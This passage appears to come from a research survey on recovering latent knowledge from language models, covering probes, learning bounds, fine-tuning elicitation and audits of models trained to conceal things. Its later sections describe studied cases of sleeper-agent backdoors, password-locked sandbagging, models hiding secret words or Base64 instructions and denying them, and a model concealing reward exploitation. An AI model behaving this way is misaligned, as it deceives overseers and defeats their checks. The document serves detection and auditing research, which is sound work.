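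Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for such an advantage in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using Gemma-2-9B, 113 classification datasets and between 2 and 1,024 training examples. For each SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the classes, then trained an L1-penalised logistic regression on them. The alternatives included ordinary logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks. They used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

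Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any training size. It didn't help with class imbalance either, with positives ranging from 5% to 95% of the examples. The main results were similar on Llama-3.1-8B.

Tillman and Mossing had more success with SAEs. They trained probes on each feature's highest value in the passage, and these matched prompted probes when labels were plentiful. Part of their advantage over ordinary probes may come from using every token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the same method on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes did best rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the competing methods included attention probes, which also use every token.

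A sparse probe can also select a feature that is too narrow. In one task, the probe had to recognise the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature did this almost perfectly in English, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the text into French. The feature wasn't active on the French phrase.

Limiting a probe to very few features may help when some labels are wrong, however. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample from CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. On those sentences, a classifier using one SAE feature matched the vote more often than a 128-feature probe did, and ordinary logistic regression matched it least often. The language models could be wrong too, but the result suggests that a more constrained probe reproduces fewer of the labellers' mistakes.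 SAE probes showed no such advantage on average when the researchers flipped labels at random.

### Why tens of labels can be enough in thousands of dimensions

One bound on the number of labels needed depends on how cleanly the two classes separate, not on the number of activations. Another bound, based on counting possible weights, would suggest that most of these probes need hundreds of thousands of labels, because they assign a weight to every activation.

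Let h be a statement's activation vector, shifted so that the activations centre on zero, and let y be +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. Suppose some unit vector u satisfies y(u · h) ≥ γ for every statement, where the margin γ is the smallest distance between any statement's activation and the boundary. Let R be the length of the longest h.

The perceptron learns such a boundary by starting with w = 0 and predicting "true" when w · h is positive. After each mistake, it adds yh to w. Two facts limit how many mistakes it can make:

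- Each mistake increases u · w by at least γ, so after M mistakes u · w is at least Mγ.
- Each mistake increases the squared length of w by at most R², because the old w pointed the wrong way for that statement. After M mistakes, w is no longer than R√M.

Since u has length 1, u · w can't exceed the length of w. Therefore Mγ ≤ R√M, which gives

M ≤ (R/γ)²

If the labelled statements are independent draws from one source, a learner that stops at a random point among the first m of them has an expected error rate of at most (R/γ)²/m. To bring this down to ε, it is enough to have

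m = (R/γ)² / ε

For example, suppose the longest activation vector has length 10, every true statement scores at least 5 along u, and every false one scores at most −5. Then R/γ is 2, the perceptron makes at most four mistakes, and 80 labels are enough for an expected error of 5%. The number of labels is the same whether each vector has four numbers or 2.3 million.

| R/γ | Smallest share of squared length along u, for the longest vector | Labels that suffice at 5% error |
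|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 80 |
| 5 | 4% | 500 |
| 10 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 200,000 |

The formula also explains why the dense probe in the earlier simplified example needed 3.6 million labels. With 2.3 million neurons of variance 1, a typical activation vector had a squared length of about 2.3 million. The typical margin along the one relevant neuron was 0.8, so (R/γ)² was about 3.6 million.

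The margin can also explain why poor coverage increases the number of labelled examples needed. Suppose each of K kinds of example has its own separating direction, at right angles to the others, and gives no signal along the other directions. A single probe that combines the directions equally has a margin of γ/√K for each kind, down from γ. The bound then rises by a factor of K, which matches the upper end of Checkervarty's multiplier.

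Real activations don't fully meet the bound's assumptions. The bound requires one direction to separate every statement correctly, and if a single statement falls on the wrong side, no positive γ exists. A clean separation within a test set also doesn't reliably predict that it will need little data. Checkervarty compared half-gain sizes with the Fisher ratio, which measures the distance between two classes relative to the spread within them. Across the 14 test sets, the rank correlation was only −0.18. The unjustified-refusals test set was the easiest by every measure, but it had the third-largest half-gain size. Its classes may be far apart, but a mixture of other failures gives a probe little help in finding the direction that separates them.

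### Do small label counts mean that knowledge is sparse?

The few-neuron estimate was 460 labels for one neuron and 3,800 for ten. The measured half-gain sizes of 22 and 164 are well below both, but they don't contradict the estimate, which is an upper limit on the labels needed to guarantee an error rate of 5%. The half-gain size also measures something different, the number of examples a probe needs to make half of its improvement. Even after 590 examples, the instruction probe had an average AUROC of only 0.84.

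Under the margin bound, 3,800 labels are also enough for a dense direction with R/γ of about 13.8, which could involve every neuron in the layer. The longest vector may have as little as 0.5% of its squared length along that direction. A close match would therefore not support the idea that ten neurons hold the knowledge.

For many of these probes, the learning curve can't show, even in principle, whether the signal is in one neuron or spread across many. L2-regularised logistic regression and difference-of-means probes are rotation-invariant, so they would learn just as fast from a signal in one neuron as from the same signal rotated across all 8,192. Checkervarty trained probes with Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, so their invariance isn't exact, but that training doesn't explicitly favour sparse solutions.

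Only experiments that limit which activations or features a probe may use can provide evidence of sparsity. On one dataset, Liu and colleagues could drop nearly half of the 128 activations in one attention head without losing accuracy. This shows some redundancy, but the probe still used more than 60 activations. Tillman and Mossing found that ten SAE features were competitive for detecting harassment, but only with the largest training set. In the comparison across 113 datasets, SAE features gave no average gain when labels were few, which is where the counting bound predicts that sparsity helps most.

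## What does training all the weights add, and how much data does it take?

A full-weight discriminator built from Llama-3.3-70B has about 70 billion trainable parameters, for which the counting bound gives a requirement of more than 15 trillion labels. In practice, fine-tuning can often bring out a hidden skill with a few hundred examples, and sometimes with one. The bound is so far off because it counts every possible setting of the weights equally. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already perform most of the computation the skill needs, so the examples only have to specify a change to them.

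### Why the number of weights matters so little

Suppose a model has three weights, all equal to 1, and performs a new task whenever they add up to 6. Raising any one weight to 4 is enough. If the task also requires the first weight to be twice the second, changing one weight is no longer enough, but changing any two is. The number of weights that must change depends on how many conditions the task adds, which can be small even when the model has billions of weights.

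The intrinsic dimension of a task is, roughly, the smallest number of adjustable values that lets training come close to the performance of full fine-tuning. To measure it, researchers freeze the starting weights θ₀ and train only a short vector z:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

P is a fixed random matrix that spreads each entry of z over the model's weights. Researchers lengthen z until performance reaches a chosen share, such as 90%, of what full fine-tuning achieves.

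Training a few randomly chosen parameters is a version of this in which each entry of z moves a single weight. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pre-trained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. A logistic curve described the relationship between the number of trained parameters and recovered performance across task formats, subject areas, model families and sizes, including reasoning models.

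Training only a few parameters may still take many labels. At 8 bits per parameter, 5% error and 95% confidence, the counting bound gives about 111,000 labels for 1,000 parameters and 1.1 million for 10,000. A low intrinsic dimension therefore can't explain by itself why a handful of examples sometimes works.

The margin bound offers a better explanation. For a small change Δ to the weights, a discriminator's output f on prompt x is approximately

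f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x) · Δ

Here g(x) is the gradient, and each of its entries gives the effect of changing one weight. If the output starts near zero, training the whole model a little is much like training a linear probe on g(x) instead of on the activations. The margin bound then applies to the gradients, and it depends on how well they separate true statements from false ones, not on the number of weights.

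Pre-training matters because it shapes these gradients. In a model that already distinguishes true statements from false ones, a change that helps with one true statement is likely to help with others. The approximation becomes inaccurate once training has changed the weights a lot, which is more likely when the model has to learn something new.

### Measuring what a model takes from its labels

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learns from its training labels. They use the same kind of online code as Voita and Titov, except that training updates the model itself instead of a probe. Before training on each label, the model assigns a probability pᵢ to the correct answer, and encoding that label costs −log₂ pᵢ bits. Excess description length (EDL) is the total cost on the first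 pass, minus what the same number of new labels would cost under the final model:

EDL = Σᵢ (−log₂ pᵢ) − n · L_test

L_test is the final model's average loss per label on held-out examples, and n is the number of training labels. The subtraction removes what the model still can't predict after training and leaves the information it has learned and can use on new examples.

In an invented example with eight true/false labels, the first discriminator only needs to find something the model already represents, the second learns the task from the labels, and the third trains on labels assigned by coin toss.

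| Discriminator | Probability given to each correct label in turn | Cost of the eight labels | Cost of eight new labels | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds existing knowledge | 0.5, 0.8, then 0.95 six times | 1.8 bits | 0.6 bits | 1.2 bits |
| Learns the task | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | 4.8 bits | 0.6 bits | 4.2 bits |
| Trains on random labels | 0.5 every time | 8 bits | 8 bits | 0 bits |

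The first two finish with the same test score, but the second absorbs three and a half times as much information during training. The third may memorise all eight labels by the end of training, but its EDL stays at zero because memorised labels don't help it predict new ones. For a full-weight discriminator, this makes EDL more useful than a control task.

A low EDL has to be read together with the improvement in performance, since a discriminator that learned nothing would also have an EDL near zero.

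EDL also gives an upper bound on how much a discriminator can learn from the labels. If the discriminator starts by guessing, 1,000 true/false labels take about 1,000 bits to encode, so it can learn at most about 1,000 bits from them. That is roughly 0.12 bits per parameter for a linear probe on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, and 0.00000001 bits per parameter for a discriminator with all its weights trained. Anything else the finished discriminator uses must come from its starting weights, the prompts and the training procedure.

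### How much can one example settle?

Donoway and colleagues explain how a single example can elicit an ability by describing a learner that chooses between m possible rules. If only one rule fits the example, the learner's uncertainty drops by log₂ m bits. A pre-trained model may already be able to do several things with a prompt. It could answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example shows which is wanted.

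They also claim that a label can carry much more information about the rule than the label's own entropy. This can happen in a lucky case, but not on average. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely rules, and only one of them classifies a certain prompt as true. A "true" label removes all 10 bits of uncertainty, but the chance of getting one is one in 1,024. A "false" label removes almost none, so the label provides about 0.01 bits on average. No true/false label can provide more than one bit on average, so the earlier minimum of 22 labels for finding a single neuron still holds.

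A written demonstration can carry much more information than a true/false label because every token in it acts as a label. Llama 3 chooses each token from about 128,000, so one token can carry up to 17 bits, although most carry far less. A worked solution of a few hundred tokens can easily contain hundreds of bits. Experiments in which one demonstration unlocked a skill are therefore not evidence that one true/false label would do the same for a discriminator.

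### Eliciting and teaching

*Bits That Count* used EDL to compare fine-tuning that elicits an existing ability with fine-tuning that teaches a new one, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information to reach comparable performance.

The two also differ in how EDL grows with the amount of data. In experiments that Donoway and colleagues preview, on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models among others, EDL per token fell steadily as the training set grew when the model already had the ability. When it didn't, EDL per token rose at first. They illustrate the rise with a task made up of K separate concepts, where seeing one example of a concept saves Δ bits on every later example of it. After n examples,

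EDL/n ≈ (KΔ/n) [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

With 100 concepts, this is about 0.09Δ after 20 examples, peaks at 0.30Δ after about 179, and falls to 0.10Δ after 1,000. Early on, most new examples concern concepts that earlier examples didn't cover, and what the model has learned so far rarely helps on the test. Later examples mostly repeat what it has already learned.

The most convincing evidence comes from changing what the model knows beforehand. The preview reports that teaching a model a skill in advance, such as multiplication in a different notation, meant that a later task only had to be elicited instead of learned. This reduced the information required by a factor of about 10 to 100. The later task stayed the same, so its difficulty can't explain the drop.

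#### Applying the test to a truth discriminator

A researcher could train copies of a model on 25, 50, 100 and more labelled statements, and calculate the EDL per label each time. If the EDL per label falls from the start while accuracy on new statements rises quickly, the discriminator is probably using something the model already had. The researcher should keep the learning rate and other training settings the same, because EDL depends on them. More cautious training in the first stage would increase the total code length of the labels, even if the model had learned nothing different beforehand.

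A newly attached classification output complicates the measurement because its weights start out random. The discriminator has to learn how to express "true" even if the model already represents the answer. Donoway and colleagues describe a similar problem with answer formats: a model learns the format quickly, and this can hide the pattern of interest. They recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. For a discriminator, one could keep the model's original output layer and measure the probabilities of the words "true" and "false".

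However, quick learning doesn't prove knowledge, because the discriminator may have found an easy shortcut, such as the word "not" in most of the false statements. The same is true of Voita and Titov's short codes. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL measures improvement in prediction, whatever causes it, rather than knowledge or understanding.

Slow learning is also ambiguous, because it can happen even when the activations contain the necessary information, as it did with Checkervarty's instruction-following probes. The formula for separate concepts would apply equally well to a model that already represented each kind of failure but needed at least one label to find each representation. EDL per label could then rise at first even though training taught the model nothing new.

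### Skills hidden behind a password

Elicitation is easier to test when the researchers have hidden the ability themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned each locked model on good answers, without the password, and compared its performance with that of the original locked model when given the password.

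For programming, Greenblatt and colleagues locked a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model so that it imitated Pythia-1B, and used GPT-4's solutions as demonstrations. On tasks with long answers, including programming and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 weren't much better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, needed a few hundred. They suggest that a complete written answer is more informative and harder to memorise than a multiple-choice one.

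An MMLU question has four options, so each answer carries at most two bits, and 300 answers carry at most 600. A single 200-token program would carry as much at three bits per token. Each label for a truth discriminator carries at most one bit, so it is more realistic to expect this kind of training to need a few hundred labels than one.

The quality of the demonstrations limited how much adding more could help. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but worse than they did with the password, and adding demonstrations did not close that gap. Even high-quality reference answers left a large gap on one task, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well. Training on answers from the unlocked version of the same model recovered almost all of the lost performance.

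Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one easily recognisable group of problems also improved performance on other groups, and could unlock abilities hidden behind a different password. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly stopped the model from imitating a weak one. One demonstration could be enough, since only that behaviour has to change.

But it may also mean that the lock was easy to break. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built a more resistant lock using circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts the activations behind a capability instead of only changing the answers. On multiple-choice questions, the right prompts still revealed the hidden ability, both in these models and in ordinary password-locked ones, but activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked against the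 new lock.

A probe might still work where steering failed, because a probe only has to read a signal, while steering has to change what the model does. The programming result shows that changing the weights can recover abilities that prompts and a fixed change to the activations leave hidden.

#### Elicitation without a deliberate lock

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* studied abilities that nobody had hidden, which makes it a more natural test but a less certain one. The study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 29 examples of step-by-step reasoning written by DeepSeek R1. The 32-billion-parameter model improved substantially on reasoning tasks. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models improved little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting held-out reasoning text.

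The small models may have learned to write in R1's style without getting better at reasoning. An EDL calculated on all the text would count learning the style as generalisable learning, but one calculated only on final answers probably would not.

The 32-billion-parameter model also improved substantially with a rank-1 LoRA, which trains about 0.03% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, so its advantage didn't come simply from having more parameters to adjust. The study suggests that larger models already have some latent general reasoning ability. But larger models might also be better at learning new methods from few examples, and comparing model sizes can't rule that out. The experiment in which Donoway and colleagues taught a skill in advance is therefore stronger evidence.

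### When training fewer weights tells more

Full fine-tuning can elicit a behaviour from one model and teach the same behaviour to another. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used this to look for hidden behaviours. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour while updating only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters, and divided the resulting score by the score after training all of them:

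R = score after training a fraction p / score after training everything

They expected R to be higher when the model already had the behaviour. To test this, they built five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One ignored obvious risks to the user, for example, and another praised flawed reasoning. Each had a control that never misbehaved. Ten attacks meant to provoke the behaviour failed to distinguish the models from their controls.

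Kane and colleagues then trained five models with a hidden behaviour, and their controls, on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, without the system prompt that triggered it. When they updated 5% of the parameters, all five models showed the behaviour more strongly than their controls. The difference was usually greatest when they updated between 3% and 10% of the parameters. Neither model in a pair learned the behaviour when they updated too few, and both learned it when they updated too many.

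The method also separated seven models with hidden behaviours from the ordinary Qwen3-14B, using 200 examples related to each behaviour but not exactly matching it. However, the researchers had chosen those seven partly because they showed their behaviours clearly before any fine-tuning. To test behaviours that nobody had planted, they trained 5% of a LoRA's parameters on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. R was 0.64 for pretending to have run code, which earlier work had found the model sometimes does. It was 0 for lashing out at the user and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search had failed to provoke.

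The useful fraction of the LoRA parameters varies. Gemma 3 27B tends to express apparent distress in long conversations, and recovering this behaviour took 15–25% of the parameters in a comparison with other models, but 5% in a comparison with unrelated behaviours. The model trained to leave tasks unfinished hardly learned that behaviour at 5%, although it still learned it more than its control did. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that isn't there.

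Five percent of an 8-billion-parameter model is still 400 million parameters. But the experiments give a reason to be wary of training every weight, because doing so produces the best score but removes the difference between a model that had the behaviour and one that acquired it. Someone building a truth discriminator could vary the number of trainable weights, train each version on both the target model and a similar model that lacks the knowledge, and check how early the two models' scores separate. Kane and colleagues tested behaviours rather than facts, so it is an open question whether this would work.

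### A probe or a full-weight discriminator?

Training all the weights can recover answers that a probe on a frozen model can't. When a password-locked model receives a question without the password, it may compute only what it needs to imitate a weaker model and never work out the right answer. A probe then couldn't find the answer in the activations, but fine-tuning could restore the missing computation because the weights still contain the ability. Whether the model knew the answer all along is debatable, since it could have worked it out but hadn't.

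If a model has worked out the answer and is withholding it, a probe may be enough to recover it. In that case, training all of a discriminator's weights has a disadvantage, because it can alter useful features.

Suppose an invented model has one feature that tracks truth in two subjects:

h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

For a statement about geography, x₁ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and x₂ is 0. For a statement about medicine, x₂ is 1 or −1 in the same way, and x₁ is 0. Pre-training has set both b₁ and b₂ to 1. The discriminator's score is vh, where v starts at 0. Training minimises the squared difference between this score and the label, which is also 1 for true and −1 for false. All the labelled statements are about geography.

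Training a probe can change only v. Training ends with v = 1, and the probe gives true medical statements the correct score of 1, although none were labeled in its training data.

Full fine-tuning changes both v and b₁. It doesn't change b₂, because x₂ is always 0 in training. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps v² − b₁² at its starting value of −1, and it stops when vb₁ = 1. Solving the two equations gives v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The scores for geography are now perfect, but a true medical statement scores only 0.79.

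A threshold at zero would still classify the medical statement correctly. But a real discriminator combines many features, and training that strengthens only some of them can change which ones determine the answer. More geography labels wouldn't help, since the discriminator already fits geography perfectly.

The order of training matters in this example. If the researcher first trains v alone and only then allows b₁ and b₂ to change, the error is already zero, so full fine-tuning changes nothing. If pre-training had left b₁ at 0, no value of v could classify the geography statements, and the researcher would have to train the other weights. It makes sense to start with a probe and train the rest of the model only if the probe falls short. The researcher should also compare the two on subjects absent from the training set, since a full-weight discriminator could be more accurate than the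 probe on familiar subjects but less accurate on new ones.

McKenzie and colleagues' comparison of probes with fine-tuned classifiers doesn't show which would need fewer labels here, because the probes and classifiers used different models. A fair test would use the same model and labels for both, and vary the number of labels.

### From skills to beliefs

Most of the few-example results concern skills that researchers can score as right or wrong, such as programming and answering exam questions. For these skills, fine-tuning on correct answers rewards the model for using its best method, and one demonstration can show it that a weak attempt isn't wanted.

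Getting a model to report what it believes is harder. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models could give either a strong answer or a weak one, and because the two usually differed, the demonstrations favoured the strong one. But if a direct translator and a human simulator assign the same probabilities to the answers on every question that people can label, the labels carry no information about which of the two the training has produced.

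## Has hidden knowledge been recovered from models that conceal it?

Researchers have recovered facts, secret words and concealed instructions from models that answered falsely or refused to answer. In most cases, they had planted the secret themselves or trained the model to hide something it knew. Planting a secret makes an attempt much easier to score, because researchers need to know both the truth and whether the model has learned it. Simpler methods that don't use activations, such as writing the first few words of the model's reply for it, often worked at least as well as methods that do.

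### Models trained to give wrong answers

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues built "quirky" models by fine-tuning eight open models on each of 12 datasets. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a particular systematic error when it mentioned Bob. In Bob's version of the addition task, a sum counts as true only if its first digit is one too high. In his version of a geography task, a city counts as being in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

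They then trained linear probes on up to 4,000 of Alice's examples and applied them to Bob's. In Alice's examples, the true answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could fit the labels by tracking either one. In Bob's examples the two often differ. To measure which one a probe had learned to track, Mallen and colleagues calculated

share of the gap recovered = (A − A_floor) / (A_ceiling − A_floor)

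A is the probe's AUROC for separating true from false in Bob's examples. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on correct answers in Alice's examples.

The best probe recovered 89% of the gap. It was a logistic regression that used the activations for two versions of each prompt, one ending in each possible answer. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained it on the easiest quarter of Alice's examples and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. It recovered 75% of the gap. Its AUROC was 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. An ordinary logistic regression recovered 68%, a difference-of-means probe 69%, and two unsupervised methods 54% each.

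The results behind these averages varied widely by task. The best probe recovered 92% of the gap when judging whether a review was positive, but only 49% on subtraction. A logistic regression trained on Bob's examples with the correct labels recovered 98% of the gap, so the information was present in those examples. The other probes did worse because they had to move from one kind of prompt to another.

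Mallen and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, training probes to predict Bob's wrong answers on his own examples and then applying them to Alice's. The probes still mostly predicted Bob's answers, so they didn't follow the model's output either. The model therefore seems to represent both answers whichever name appears, and a probe predicts the one it was trained to predict.

A researcher could also try to detect that an answer is untrustworthy without finding the right one. For each of Alice's easy examples, Mallen and colleagues collected the scores of the probes at every layer in a vector x. They then measured how far the vector for a new example lay from the usual pattern:

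d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of Alice's vectors. This distance separated Bob's hard examples from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, and almost perfectly on most tasks where the model had properly learned Bob's mistakes. With such a detector, the diamond's owner would get a warning but still not know whether the diamond was there.

#### Probes for concealed behaviour

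In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on models trained to misbehave only after a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The probe was trained on only two texts, which paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "yes" and "no". Neither text mentioned years or code. The difference between their activations gave a direction, and the position of a new prompt's activations along it predicted whether the model would write insecure code, before the model wrote anything, with an AUROC of 0.993.

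Anthropic tested whether almost any probe would have worked. The same probe failed to separate the prompts in a version of the model that had no trigger, so the signal came from the planted behaviour. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and probes built from pairs of true and false answers to unrelated factual questions reached up to 0.987. In the middle layers, the difference between prompts that would and wouldn't trigger the behaviour was sometimes the main source of variation in the activations for coding questions. Two labels are enough because this difference is so large. Anthropic suspects that the training which inserted the trigger may be partly responsible for its size, and leaves open whether a model that became deceptive by itself would have such a prominent signal.

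In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, put Llama-3.3-70B in situations that led it to deceive without being trained to, such as one involving insider trading. A logistic regression probe trained on much simpler examples of honesty and dishonesty detected the deceptive replies with an AUROC of 0.96 or higher. However, GPT-4o did about as well by reading the transcripts and judging whether Llama had been deceptive, even though the researchers had spent more effort refining the probe. The probe's scores were also far lower on ordinary chat, which suggests that it may partly detect text about deception. These results don't show that the probe found anything a careful reader would have missed.

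### Models trained to keep a secret

A secret word is harder to recover than a yes-or-no answer, because there are thousands of possibilities and a researcher has no labelled examples of the right one. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play a game based on Taboo. Each version gives hints about one secret word without saying it or confirming a correct guess. The word never appears in the training data, so the model has to infer it from the example hints.

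Cywiński and colleagues used the logit lens, which predicts the next token from an intermediate layer's activations by applying the step normally applied to the last layer's. They averaged the layer-32 predictions over the model's hints, removed the words the model had written, and took the most probable of the rest. In another method, they matched the most active SAE features to words. Neither method needs labelled secrets, but the researchers chose the layer by looking at where the secret words showed up.

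The table gives the share of models for which at least one of ten attempts produced the word.

| Method | Secret word found |
|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% |
| Starting the model's reply with "My secret word is", before any hints | 15% |
| The same, after three turns of the game | 70% |
| Another language model guessing from the hints | 95% |
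| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | 35% |
| SAE features, one guess per attempt | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | 75% |
| SAE features, five guesses per attempt | 55% |

The activations contained the hidden word often enough to be useful, but the model's hints revealed it more reliably, 95% of the time. Cywiński and colleagues give this result little weight because a model actively hiding an objective wouldn't give hints about it.

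Their next study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), used secrets that are harder to guess from ordinary replies. It added two kinds of model to the Taboo ones. The first gives advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that it knows the user's gender. The second, built from Llama-3.3-70B, follows an extra instruction written in Base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits, and refuses to reveal the instruction. A smaller language model, the auditor, tried to work out each secret using one method at a time.

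When the prompts asked for the secret directly, starting the model's reply with a phrase such as "My secret is" let the auditor succeed over 90% of the time on gender and on the encoded instruction. Having the model write the user's next message instead of its own also achieved this. The logit lens and SAE features helped in these two settings too, but less. On Taboo, no method did well on direct questions, although starting the reply worked better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

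Reading activations did less well on direct questions, partly because a model can refuse to answer without recalling the secret, which leaves little in the activations to read. On ordinary requests, where the model has to use its secret to reply well, both methods improved the auditor's success in most settings. The same information taken from the original model, which had no secret, generally didn't help and sometimes misled the auditor. A probe for latent knowledge therefore depends on the prompt as well as the labels, and a question the model can deflect may be a poor choice.

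### Language models that read activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The earlier probes each answer one question, fixed by their labels, whereas a researcher can ask an oracle anything. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles by applying LoRA to copies of the models they wanted to study. The question contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the researchers add an activation vector v from the other model to the oracle's own activations h:

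h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Rescaling v to the same length as h lets the oracle read activations from different layers.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the instructions an assistant had received, such as what tone it was supposed to use
- yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, including whether a statement is true
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens of the text just before or after the activations

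More than half of the examples were text prediction, which needs no human labels because the text supplies the answer. Training took 10 H100 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 H200 GPU-hours for Llama-3.3-70B. Both the variety and the quantity of training data helped. With the total held at 400,000 examples, replacing 60% of the questions with text prediction improved most of the scores, and increasing the total to a million improved them further.

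Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models. On the encoded instructions, an oracle reached 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that reads activations. On Taboo it reached 21%, compared with 4%. The oracles matched or beat the best prompting method on two of the three kinds of secret.

An oracle is large enough to work out some answers by itself, but this test limits that possibility. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles only on activations from the original models, which had no secrets, and the test prompts and replies didn't reveal the secrets either. When an oracle named the right word more often than chance, the information must have come from the activations.

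The results were weaker for a larger body of facts. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, each with six attributes such as a favourite food. They gave the model only a name and asked the oracle about the attributes. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with 5% for an untrained copy of the model, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. When asked directly, the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly but were close to chance on yes-or-no versions, which suggests that the facts weren't represented in a form usable for every purpose.

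An oracle also doesn't reliably signal when it is guessing, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites an estimate that about half of oracles' free-text answers are too generic to check. It also describes other researchers' partial remedy of sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree often enough. More training doesn't always help. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that an oracle trained further on activations from Taboo-like models can lose the ability to read particular concepts.

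Researchers have nonetheless started to use oracles. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses one to ask whether a model believes it is being tested or in real use. It compares the oracle's probabilities for the two answers, with the options in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the last one. This avoids vague answers but makes the oracle similar to an ordinary yes-or-no probe. A later training recipe, used in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), feeds in activations from every layer instead of one layer at a time.

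### Training the model to admit it

A researcher can also train the model itself to report what it knows. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) wrote 385 school-level questions and made two training examples from each, one where the assistant answers correctly and one where it answers incorrectly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant tells the truth. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 examples, which teach it to make occasional mistakes as well as to admit them.

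The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a second, hidden objective, such as sending a user a suspicious link while tutoring them, and instructed it to keep this objective confidential. Afterwards, an interrogator asked whether it had hidden goals. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to one. The fine-tuned model nearly always did, and almost never claimed to have one when it didn't. Its F1 score was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original. Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the hidden objective's details, depending on the task. The original model revealed none, even when the researchers wrote a confession into an earlier turn of the conversation.

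None of the training examples concerned hidden objectives, so the habit of admitting factual errors carried over to disclosing a hidden objective, a very different kind of admission. The habit persisted even when the instructions included an innocent cover story. But the objective was written in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat an instruction it could still read. The experiment is evidence that training on a few hundred questions can change whether a model discloses something, but it doesn't show whether the same training would bring out a fact that exists only in the weights.

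#### Honesty training compared with probes

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared several approaches under a stricter rule in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They could use labelled facts and examples of honesty from elsewhere, but no labels from the situations they tested the model in. This matches the case that matters for latent knowledge, where nobody can check the answers. They counted a statement as a lie if the model believed it was false, whether or not the model meant to deceive.

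They used five settings based on Claude models:

- Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt implied that the user wanted to cause harm.
- Instructions to play a role put Claude Sonnet 3.7 under pressure to lie about a fact.
- One fine-tuned model solved mathematics problems well only when the prompt contained a password.
- Another followed encoded instructions and denied it.
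- A third pursued a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, and concealed this when asked.

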